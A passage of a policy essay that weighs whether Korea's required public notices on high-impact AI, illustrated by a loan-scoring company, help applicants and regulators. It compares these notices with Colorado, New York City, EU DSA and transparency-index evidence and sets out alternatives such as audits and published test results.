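> The bank decides on your loan, but we produced the score it used. If the bank refused you, you can use the form on this page or call our review desk to ask for your score, the facts that lowered it most and the source of each fact. We will answer within ten days. If a fact is wrong, or the score overlooks something important, you can ask for a review and send us any documents you have. We will confirm receipt within two working days. A credit analyst who did not build the system will assess your case without using it and send you a decision, with reasons, within 20 days. If we change your score, we will send the new one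 to the bank the same day. Our contracts require banks to reconsider the application within ten days. If our mistake cost you money, we will compensate you up to 5 million won. You can also complain about the bank to the Financial Supervisory Service.

The company can't overturn a refusal, so it needs a contract that requires the bank to cooperate before it promises anything. Without that contract, an applicant could win the review, receive a better score and still not get the loan.

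Eichen's account of the guideline includes no deadline for human review. Twenty days is a guess at what a small company could manage, and it may be too slow for someone who has already paid a deposit on a flat.

Reviews also cost money. If banks use the system on 100,000 applications a month and refuse 30% of them, and 1% of refused applicants ask for a review, the company will have 300 reviews a month. At two hours each, that's 600 hours of work, or about four full-time analysts, whom the company could avoid paying for by publishing a vague entry.

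### What became of Colorado's website statement

Colorado once planned to require a public statement much like the Korean notice. Its AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered developers of high-risk AI systems and "deployers", the organisations that use them. Each had to publish a summary of the kinds of high-risk system it offered or used and how it managed the risk of discrimination. Deployers also had to describe the nature, source and extent of the information they collected. A bank that bought loan scores would therefore have needed its own statement, unless it qualified for the law's exemption for supervised banks. In Korea, only the company that sells the scores would clearly need one.

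No company ever had to post a notice under Colorado's original AI Act, which Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) describes as "never implemented". Lawmakers postponed the law from February to June 2026, and xAI sued to block it. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The new law drops the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

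Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), applies from 1 January 2027. A deployer must tell people that it uses automated technology in decisions about them, and can do this with a prominent public notice near the point of the transaction. The law does not require a general website statement about systems and their risks. If the technology materially influences a refusal, the deployer must explain within 30 days what it decided and what part the technology played. The person can then ask for the system's name, its developer and the sources of the personal data, correct factual errors, and request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

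Colorado has mostly kept the protections for individuals in its 2024 law, which already offered correction and human review, but has dropped the public web page. The state's privacy rules still require some public disclosure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that profile people for lending and similar decisions must describe the logic in a privacy notice and state whether they have evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias.

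Colorado's draft rules are much more specific than the Korean decree. Under the August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a deployer can't explain a refusal by citing its "internal standards or policies", but "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. If a score contributed to the decision, the person must receive the score and learn which data produced it. A deployer that can't explain how the technology influenced the decision violates the rules.

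The draft also gives deployers 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete it. The reviewer should, where feasible, be independent of whoever made the original decision, and must not use automated decision-making technology in the review. But the review can be minimal. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer can stop after finding that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the limit. Such a review would not help a self-employed applicant in Seoul whose seasonal income the system ignores by design, which is why the sample entry includes a promise to assess the case afresh.

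Colorado revised these rules on 6 October, so some details may have changed. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) still considers several provisions unworkable and wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Individuals can't sue under the law, and companies will usually get 60 days to fix a breach if it can be fixed. In the xAI case, the state also agreed not to enforce the law, or any replacement, until after a ruling on xAI's expected request for an injunction.

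### Six links between a notice and a benefit

For a public notice to help a loan applicant, six things have to go right:

1. The company posts the notice.
2. The applicant finds it in time to act on it.
3. The applicant reads it.
4. The applicant understands it.
5. It bears on a choice the applicant has.
6. That choice changes what happens to the applicant.

The losses compound across the six links. If each link works for 90% of the people who got past the previous one, 53% of applicants benefit. At 70%, only 12% do. If any link fails completely, nobody benefits.

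Most loan applicants don't benefit from the notice because they can't choose the system that scores them. A shopkeeper might read the notice a month before applying and correctly conclude that the system is unreliable for people with seasonal income, but the bank chose the software and the shopkeeper can't ask for a different one. They could try another bank, but the notice doesn't have to list the software company's customers, so the other bank may buy the same scores or use a worse system.

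The shopkeeper might still learn how to improve their application. If the notice revealed that credit-card debt counts heavily, they could pay off a card before applying. But most people already know that debt counts against them, and a company that fears applicants will game its system won't publish much more than that.

The bank can choose its supplier, and if it acted on the weakness it might help shopkeepers who never read what the provider publishes. But its interests only partly match theirs, because a bank that wrongly refuses a reliable borrower loses the interest on one loan, while the borrower may lose the shop.

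A law can create the missing choice. California's rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, require a business to let people opt out of the technology or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The business must notify people before the decision and tell them what happens if they opt out. But as Zweifel-Keegan explains, the rules apply only when the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. They would not cover a bank whose loan officer understands the score, considers the other evidence and has authority to depart from the score.

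### Do the notices exist?

New York City introduced a similar duty in hiring before Korea did. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so an employer with no notice might have been breaking the law or might have had no duty to post one. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance", and it prevents the study from showing how many employers complied. Korea's self-classification creates the same difficulty. The study also covers only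 the law's first months, so it can't show how many employers comply now.

A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools didn't reach the right department.

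Relying on complaints was probably a mistake. Candidates who receive no notice have no reason to suspect that a tool was involved, so they don't complain. Korea's ministry also depends partly on complaints.

### Finding, reading and understanding

Even when a document is one click away, hardly anyone opens it. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of them left before they could have read much of it.

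A loan applicant has more at stake than someone buying a program, so might be more likely to look at the notice. But the shoppers were already on the seller's website, while the applicant is on the bank's website or at a counter and would have to find the notice on the site of a company whose name they may not know.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider make the general case against such duties in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that lawmakers like disclosure because it is cheap and offends few people, and that each new disclosure looks reasonable by itself. But people meet too many disclosures to give each one much attention, and many lack the knowledge to use what they read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that simplifying the text doesn't solve this, because the underlying decision is still complicated, and that people mostly want advice rather than data.

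Much of this applies to the loan scorer's notice. "Scores depend mainly on income, debts and occupation" is easy to read, but applicants can't understand what it means for their own application unless they know how much each fact counts and how other applicants compare.

But disclosure sometimes works, as Bertrand and Morse (2011) found in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*. They had American payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, hand customers their cash in printed envelopes. One version showed in dollars how the fees would add up if the customer kept renewing the loan. Customers who received it took out roughly a tenth fewer payday loans over the following months.

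Customers didn't have to search for that information. They received it with the cash, could read it in seconds and could use it to decide whether to borrow again. The refused applicant in Seoul wants to borrow but doesn't control that decision.

Weil, Fung, Graham and Fagotto found a similar pattern when they compared eight American disclosure systems in *The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies* (2006). They argue that disclosure works when it becomes "embedded" in the decisions of both readers and companies. Readers must get the information where and when they already make a choice, and companies must notice their reactions and respond. A link in the bank's refusal message would be embedded in an applicant's decision, unlike a page on the scoring company's website, because the applicant has to decide at that point whether to accept the refusal.

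### What people do when they learn that AI is involved

Recent experiments show that a short AI notice can change people's behaviour, though it is less clear that they benefit. In *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse ran a dozen studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed that AI would assess them, for a job for example, presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive or emotional than people who expected a human assessor. They seemed to think AI valued this.

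The notice gave applicants an advantage if they were right about the particular system, but otherwise they hid qualities that might have got them the job. A notice would be more useful if it stated what the system measures, but Korea requires only that it mention AI.

Notices also affect trust. In 13 experiments reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people trusted someone who disclosed using AI for a task less than someone who didn't disclose it. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. These experiments mostly concerned people using AI in their own work, so they are only indirect evidence about loan decisions.

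A notice that says only that a business uses AI doesn't help people tell a bad system from a good one, so it may lower their trust without protecting them from bad systems. A careful lender that discloses its AI clearly may then lose customers to one that mentions it only in its terms of service. Businesses that expect this have a reason to make the notice hard to find.

### Whether outcomes improve

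For years, restaurant hygiene grades were the best evidence that disclosure improves people's lives. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display an A, B or C from their latest inspection at the entrance. Unlike the loan applicant, a diner seemed able to see the disclosure in time to use it, understand it at once and choose another restaurant.

Jin and Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that restaurant inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The last result made the grades famous because it suggested that a card in a window had prevented serious illness.

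The finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduced illness hasn't survived re-examination. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used more hospital data and added official reports of illness. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades began, and that illness then fell as the outbreak faded. They also found the same apparent benefit when they applied the original method to nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

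The re-analysis concerns illness rather than demand, so diners may still have chosen cleaner restaurants. But if the health benefit is doubtful even for a letter grade posted on a restaurant's door, it would take much better evidence to show that a Korean company's web page helps applicants.

### Readers who act for others

The strongest reply is that most users don't have to read the notice to benefit from it. One version is the "informed minority" argument, that a few careful shoppers can force a seller to improve its terms for everyone. Bakos and colleagues tested this and found only one or two readers per thousand shoppers, which is probably too few for a seller to worry about.

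Intermediaries are more promising because one who reads a notice can inform millions of people. The best precedent is in mortgage lending, where American law has required lenders since the 1970s to disclose where they make loans. Few borrowers have ever looked at the figures, but in 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used them in its series "The Color of Money" to show that Atlanta's banks lent far more in white neighbourhoods than in black ones with similar incomes. Banks soon promised tens of millions of dollars in new loans. Community groups across the country used the same kind of data to pressure lenders.

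Those reporters had figures in a common format that covered every large lender and showed what the lenders had done. A Korean notice describes what one company plans to do, in that company's own words. The training-data tracker run from Dublin shows that intermediaries can also use descriptions, but its graders could compare them with an official template, which Korea lacks.

The repealed Colorado statement would have been easier to find, because banks as well as developers would have had to publish one. But it would have been a summary in the company's own words, so its loss matters less than it seems to. An intermediary may learn more from the letters that Colorado's new law requires. A legal-aid lawyer who collected two hundred of them could see that one bank keeps refusing people for the same reason, and would have the score and its sources for each case.

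### Help after the harm

The other part of the reply concerns people who have already lost something. They have a reason to read the notice, they need to understand only their own case, and they have a choice if the notice comes with a remedy.

Evidence from American health insurance suggests that such people do act more often, and that acting can benefit them. The research organisation KFF reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that private insurers in the federal programme for older people refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

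People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate doesn't mean that four-fifths of all refusals were wrong. We also can't safely compare the 11.7% of refusals that were appealed with the tiny share of shoppers who open a licence. Still, hundreds of thousands of people got a better decision, many of them with help from a doctor who knew how to appeal. Nearly nine in ten refusals went unchallenged, so a right of appeal doesn't change the outcome for most people.

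Credit reports are a closer parallel. In a 2012 study for Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers check their credit reports with the help of a trained assistant. About a quarter found a possible error that mattered. After they disputed the errors, 13% of all participants saw a credit score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. Without the assistant's help, participants would presumably have found fewer errors.

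A refused applicant in Seoul could benefit in the same way if the bank's refusal message named the scoring company, linked to its review desk and mentioned the right to a recalculation under the Credit Information Act. The company can promise the review and the deadline in its public notice, but the decree doesn't require the bank to include that link in its message.

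## Whether regulators learn anything they could not get by asking

An official at the Ministry of Science and ICT could also read the loan-scoring company's notice, but seems to have little reason to. The notice gives only the main points of the company's plans, without any trade secrets, while the company must keep the full plans and supporting records for five years. Article 40 of the Act lets the ministry demand documents and inspect the company's premises if it suspects a breach, according to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*. An official who wants the error rate for borrowers over 60 would do better to ask for the test results than to look on the company's website.

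This argument holds for a company already under investigation, but the ministry can't demand documents from just any company. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include IBM and OpenAI, explained in December 2025 that Article 40 covers actual or suspected breaches of certain duties, including those for high-impact AI in Article 34(1). An official has to know that a company exists and have some reason to suspect it of a breach before asking for anything.

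Publication could help the ministry. It might decide to inspect a company whose notice is missing, or hold a company to a promise it has published. If notices are comparable, the ministry might also see which companies lag behind. Outsiders might find errors that officials miss.

The alliance considers the ministry's power too broad. It wants the ministry to investigate only when it has reasonable grounds to believe a breach has occurred, and to visit sites only with a court's permission. If the government agreed, public notices would matter more, because officials would need evidence from other sources before they could ask the company for any.

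### When a page is missing

A missing document is informative only to someone who knows it was required. In Britain, for example, companies with a yearly turnover of £36 million or more have had to publish an annual statement on slavery in their business and supply chains since 2015. The government had no list of the companies covered, and an independent review estimated in 2019 that about 40% of them were not complying at all. A central registry opened in 2021, but its use is voluntary, so a company's absence from it doesn't show that the company failed to publish. A company can also comply by stating that it has taken no steps against slavery.

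Britain's register of government algorithms had a better starting point, because everyone knows which departments exist. Central departments have had to describe their more significant algorithms in it since 2024. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, criticised slow progress because the register held only 33 records. This is a documented official use of a disclosure system, but the committee relied on the small number of records rather than their contents, and the register could not show which algorithms were missing.

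According to the EU commissioner responsible, the AI Office sent developers formal requests in August 2026 partly because of a missing training-data summary. General-purpose models are easy to find because their developers advertise them, but a system that scores loans for four banks can go unnoticed for years. Korea has no list of such systems.

If the loan-scoring company posts a notice and a competitor with a nearly identical product does not, an official could still reasonably ask the competitor why. The loan-scoring company might also file a complaint. But under the draft decree, as the Business Software Alliance describes it, the ministry may decline to investigate a complaint made for the complainant's private interest. That could exclude complaints from competitors, who probably know the market best.

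The ministry could find most suppliers of loan scores by asking banks which systems they use. It could also require every provider to submit a link to its notice, and publish a list of the links. The list would cost very little, but it would miss companies that wrongly concluded the law does not cover them.

### Promises that the ministry can enforce

The ministry can already enforce the plan in the company's files, which contains more than the public version. Publishing the plan therefore adds little to the ministry's legal powers, though it may add some useful evidence.

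The European Commission used both a direct request and a published report in its case against the social media platform X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In October 2023 it sent X a formal request for information, after receiving indications that illegal content was spreading there. It opened formal proceedings in December. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*, the decision to open them drew on X's replies, a risk assessment that X had submitted in September, and a transparency report that X had published in November. The Commission was already asking questions three weeks before the transparency report appeared.

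Public and confidential documents are most useful when an inspector can compare them. If the loan-scoring company promises quarterly tests on its website but its files show one test a year, it has either neglected its plan or published a misleading notice. A dated copy of the page would also help if the company rewrote its plan after hearing about the investigation. These comparisons require a notice that contains something definite, such as a test date or an error limit. The Korean decree requires neither. It also does not require companies to keep old versions online, though the ministry could at least save copies itself.

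### Comparing companies

An official can compare companies only if they answer the same questions in the same units. The Korean decree lists four items but sets no format for them. One company might write that it "regularly reviews" its system and another that it tests 50,000 loans every March, and the official could not tell whether the first company does less checking or just describes it in less detail.

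The DSA goes much further. Platforms must send the Commission a record each time they remove or restrict something a user posted, and most of these records go into a public database. Platforms also publish periodic reports with totals, and since July 2025 these reports have had to follow common templates.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks the two sources against each other for the second half of 2025, using all 630 million records from eight large platforms. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of use, which both sources should count in the same way.

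| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 million | 172 million |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 184 million |
| TikTok | 169 million | 259 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 20 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.2 million | 30 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4 million |
| X | None | 21 million |

An official who relied on the database could easily pursue the wrong company. TikTok took about 280 times as many moderation actions per user as X according to the database, but only about four and a half times as many according to the two companies' reports. X sends the database only its decisions about illegal content, which leaves out most of its moderation.

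Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is right, or why the sources differ. A platform may have made a mistake, or its teams may count actions differently. Officials can still use the discrepancies to ask a precise question, which they could not do with a Korean notice that contains no figures. But a common template does not guarantee comparable answers, and all eight platforms departed from the Commission's instructions in some way.

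### Errors that officials miss

Anyone with a population table could spot some errors in the platforms' reports. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. The law also counts businesses and foreign visitors as users, but Trujillo and colleagues found the figure far too high even after adding every Dutch business and an average month's tourists.

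Earlier research had criticised the reports for inconsistent formats and poor explanations, and the Commission responded by introducing the common templates. This is good evidence for this gain, because outsiders changed how a regulator collects information. However, many of the old problems remained in the first reports to use the templates.

Researchers can also have plenty of data and still not learn what they want to know. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) studied 1.58 billion database records from the months around the 2024 European elections and found no meaningful change in how platforms reported enforcing their rules. They could not tell whether the platforms had not adapted to the elections or the database had hidden the changes.

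Officials may need to look inside a company even to assess what it discloses publicly. In May 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's public archive of advertisements was too hard to search. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission preliminarily findings*, the Commission had studied internal documents, tested TikTok's tools and interviewed experts. An outsider could have tested the tools but could not have read the internal documents.

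Outsiders can help regulators without reading any disclosure. In the Commission's investigation of Meta, the Irish regulator passed on dozens of user complaints, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A refused applicant in Seoul could likewise complain to the ministry about a bad score without having seen the notice.

The notice helps most when somebody outside the ministry knows a fact that contradicts it. Suppose the loan-scoring company promises to suspend the system whenever its error rate exceeds 10%. If a bank sees the rate reach 14% among its own customers and still receives scores, it has a reason to call the ministry. The bank would not know to call if the promise were only in a confidential file. This works only if the notice contains a fact or promise that somebody else can check, and the Korean format lets the company decide whether to include one.

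### What companies publish when nobody requires it

A duty to publish adds nothing if companies would publish the same information anyway. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether they would. It graded 13 developers of foundation models, another name for general-purpose AI models, on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company discloses how much data it used. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with some help from an AI agent. Two graders scored each answer separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then respond.

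The average score in this edition, the most recent, was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall since 2024 exaggerates how much companies changed, because 55 questions were new, only nine were unchanged, and some low-scoring companies were included for the first time. But seven of the nine companies graded in both 2024 and this edition scored lower, including Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18.

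Companies were most secretive about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing power. Every company published its terms of use and a log of changes to its model. Companies seem willing to publish what customers need to use a product, or what protects the company in a dispute.

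Some of the questions resemble parts of the Korean notice. Only three of the 13 companies disclosed how they organise the staff who build and release their model, and only four published risk test results when they released it. Without a duty to publish, the loan-scoring company might well disclose nothing about how it organises risk management.

But it sells only to businesses, unlike most of these developers. The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), also sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. A bank may therefore get better information through its contract than from the notice, but the ministry would not see the contract unless it asked.

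The index also shows that asking in public can work without legal powers. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their models from theft, although they had promised the US government to do so. The index included a question on this, and eight of its 13 companies now disclose their measures, some because the index prompted them to.

But companies can stop cooperating. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) found that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year. Wan and colleagues expected legal duties to work better than requests, and predicted that the EU's training-data summaries would raise scores in the next edition.

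### What the critics would change

ITIF would replace most of the rules on high-impact AI. It argues that plans and reports show whether a company followed the right steps, but not whether its system is fair, safe or reliable. Instead, each ministry would set measurable outcomes for AI in its own field, and the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science would design the tests. For lending, the financial regulator might set a maximum error rate for every age group and let each company decide how to meet it.

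This is a strong objection to the present notice, which the company could complete perfectly while its scores got worse. But performance takes time to measure. If the company counts a loan as good only after two years of repayments, nobody can calculate a new system's error rate in its first two years. Until then, an inspector can only check whether the company chose its data carefully and has someone ready to stop the system. A target also misses harms that nobody thought to measure, such as a review desk that never answers the phone.

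ITIF proposes that Korea's AI Safety Research Institute test systems already in use, track failures and publish its findings. Disclosure would continue, but the public would read an independent tester's results instead of the company's description of itself.

Industry complains mainly about cost and confusion. The Stimson Center reports a December 2025 survey in which 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. This is unsurprising, since the government was still taking comments on the draft decree until 22 December, a month before the law took effect. The survey measured how ready the start-ups felt at that time, not the cost of complying.

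The overlap between companies' duties is a more lasting problem. The Business Software Alliance wants to remove the rule that lets a business rely on its supplier's compliance if the business makes no major change to the system. It points out that businesses nearly always adjust AI to their own needs, and do not know how much they can change before they count as developers. Two companies might both write a risk plan for the same system, or each might assume the other had written it.

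These are good reasons to clarify the duties and perhaps simplify the plans, but weaker reasons to drop the notice, because a company that has already written a plan can summarise it in a few hours. The legal risk of making a public promise is a larger burden than writing the summary, but that risk is lower for a company that keeps its promises.

Civil-society groups object that disclosure takes the place of real limits. The Stimson Center gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. Under the AI Basic Act, xAI would have had to label the images, but the label would not have protected the people in them. The Act also sets no maximum error rate for loan scoring, so a company could publish a very high one and still comply.

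Other laws can set the limits. Korea already punishes people who make sexual deepfakes, for example. Abolishing the notice would not create new limits, and published error rates would help campaigners show where they are needed. But the groups are right that a government can point to its disclosure rules when it would rather not ban anything. It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody can observe the laws that would have passed otherwise.

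### Four alternatives for the loan scorer

Suppose the company's spring test shows a 14% error rate for borrowers over 60, above the 10% limit. The current notice does not have to mention this. The table shows who would find out under four other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who learns about the 14% | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | The ministry | Nobody reads the file or acts on it |
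| Outside audit | The auditor, and whoever receives the report | The company picks a lenient auditor |
| Published test results | Everyone | The company picks a flattering test |
| Access for vetted researchers | The researchers, and the public if they publish | The company delays, or nobody applies |

Confidential filing best solves the original problem, because the ministry would receive the figure without first having to suspect anything. The company could also include trade secrets and admit problems more freely. The workload looks manageable, since four or five full-time officials could read quarterly results for 500 systems if each file took half a day. But if those officials ignored the 14%, no bank or newspaper would know. Outsiders may struggle to see such files even when they ask. The Commission refused a request for one platform's risk assessment for 2023, and the dispute led to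 the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*.

An outside audit tests whether the figure is true. The auditor could take a sample of old loans, run them through the system and compare the scores with what borrowers repaid. This would expose a company that had left its worst cases out of its own test. An audit is the most expensive option for a small firm. The company would also normally pay the auditor, who would want to be hired again. The ministry could reduce that problem by choosing the auditor itself, perhaps for a few companies each year.

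Published test results would add the most to the present notice. Banks could compare suppliers, and the ministry could see at once which system had the highest error rate. The ministry would have to fix the test in advance, including the types of loans, the age groups and the definition of an error. Otherwise the results may mean little. YouTube reported that its automated moderation had a recall (the share of rule-breaking material a system catches) of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. Those figures would mean that YouTube catches almost every bad advertisement and almost no bad videos, and Trujillo and colleagues doubt that the two are comparable. They recommend that software check every report against the template before publication. This would catch missing or impossible entries but not invented ones, which occasional audits could deal with.

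Vetted researchers could ask questions that no template includes. With confidential access to the two million loan records, they might find that the four banks define default differently, or that the data include hardly any farmers. The company would have to protect the borrowers' privacy, perhaps by letting researchers work only on its own computers.

The EU has already had difficulty getting platforms to give researchers access to data. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes platforms' responses as typically slow and vague. In October 2025, the European Commission said it had now sent four platforms preliminary findings on researchers' access to data. TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law, and Meta denied any breach. New rules giving approved researchers access to non-public data took effect on 29 October,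 according to CADE's *EU Commission finds Meta and TikTok may have breached transparency rules*. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) still reported that researchers' access had not proved reliable. Hundreds of academics want data from TikTok, but a small supplier of credit scores in Seoul might open its records and receive no applications.
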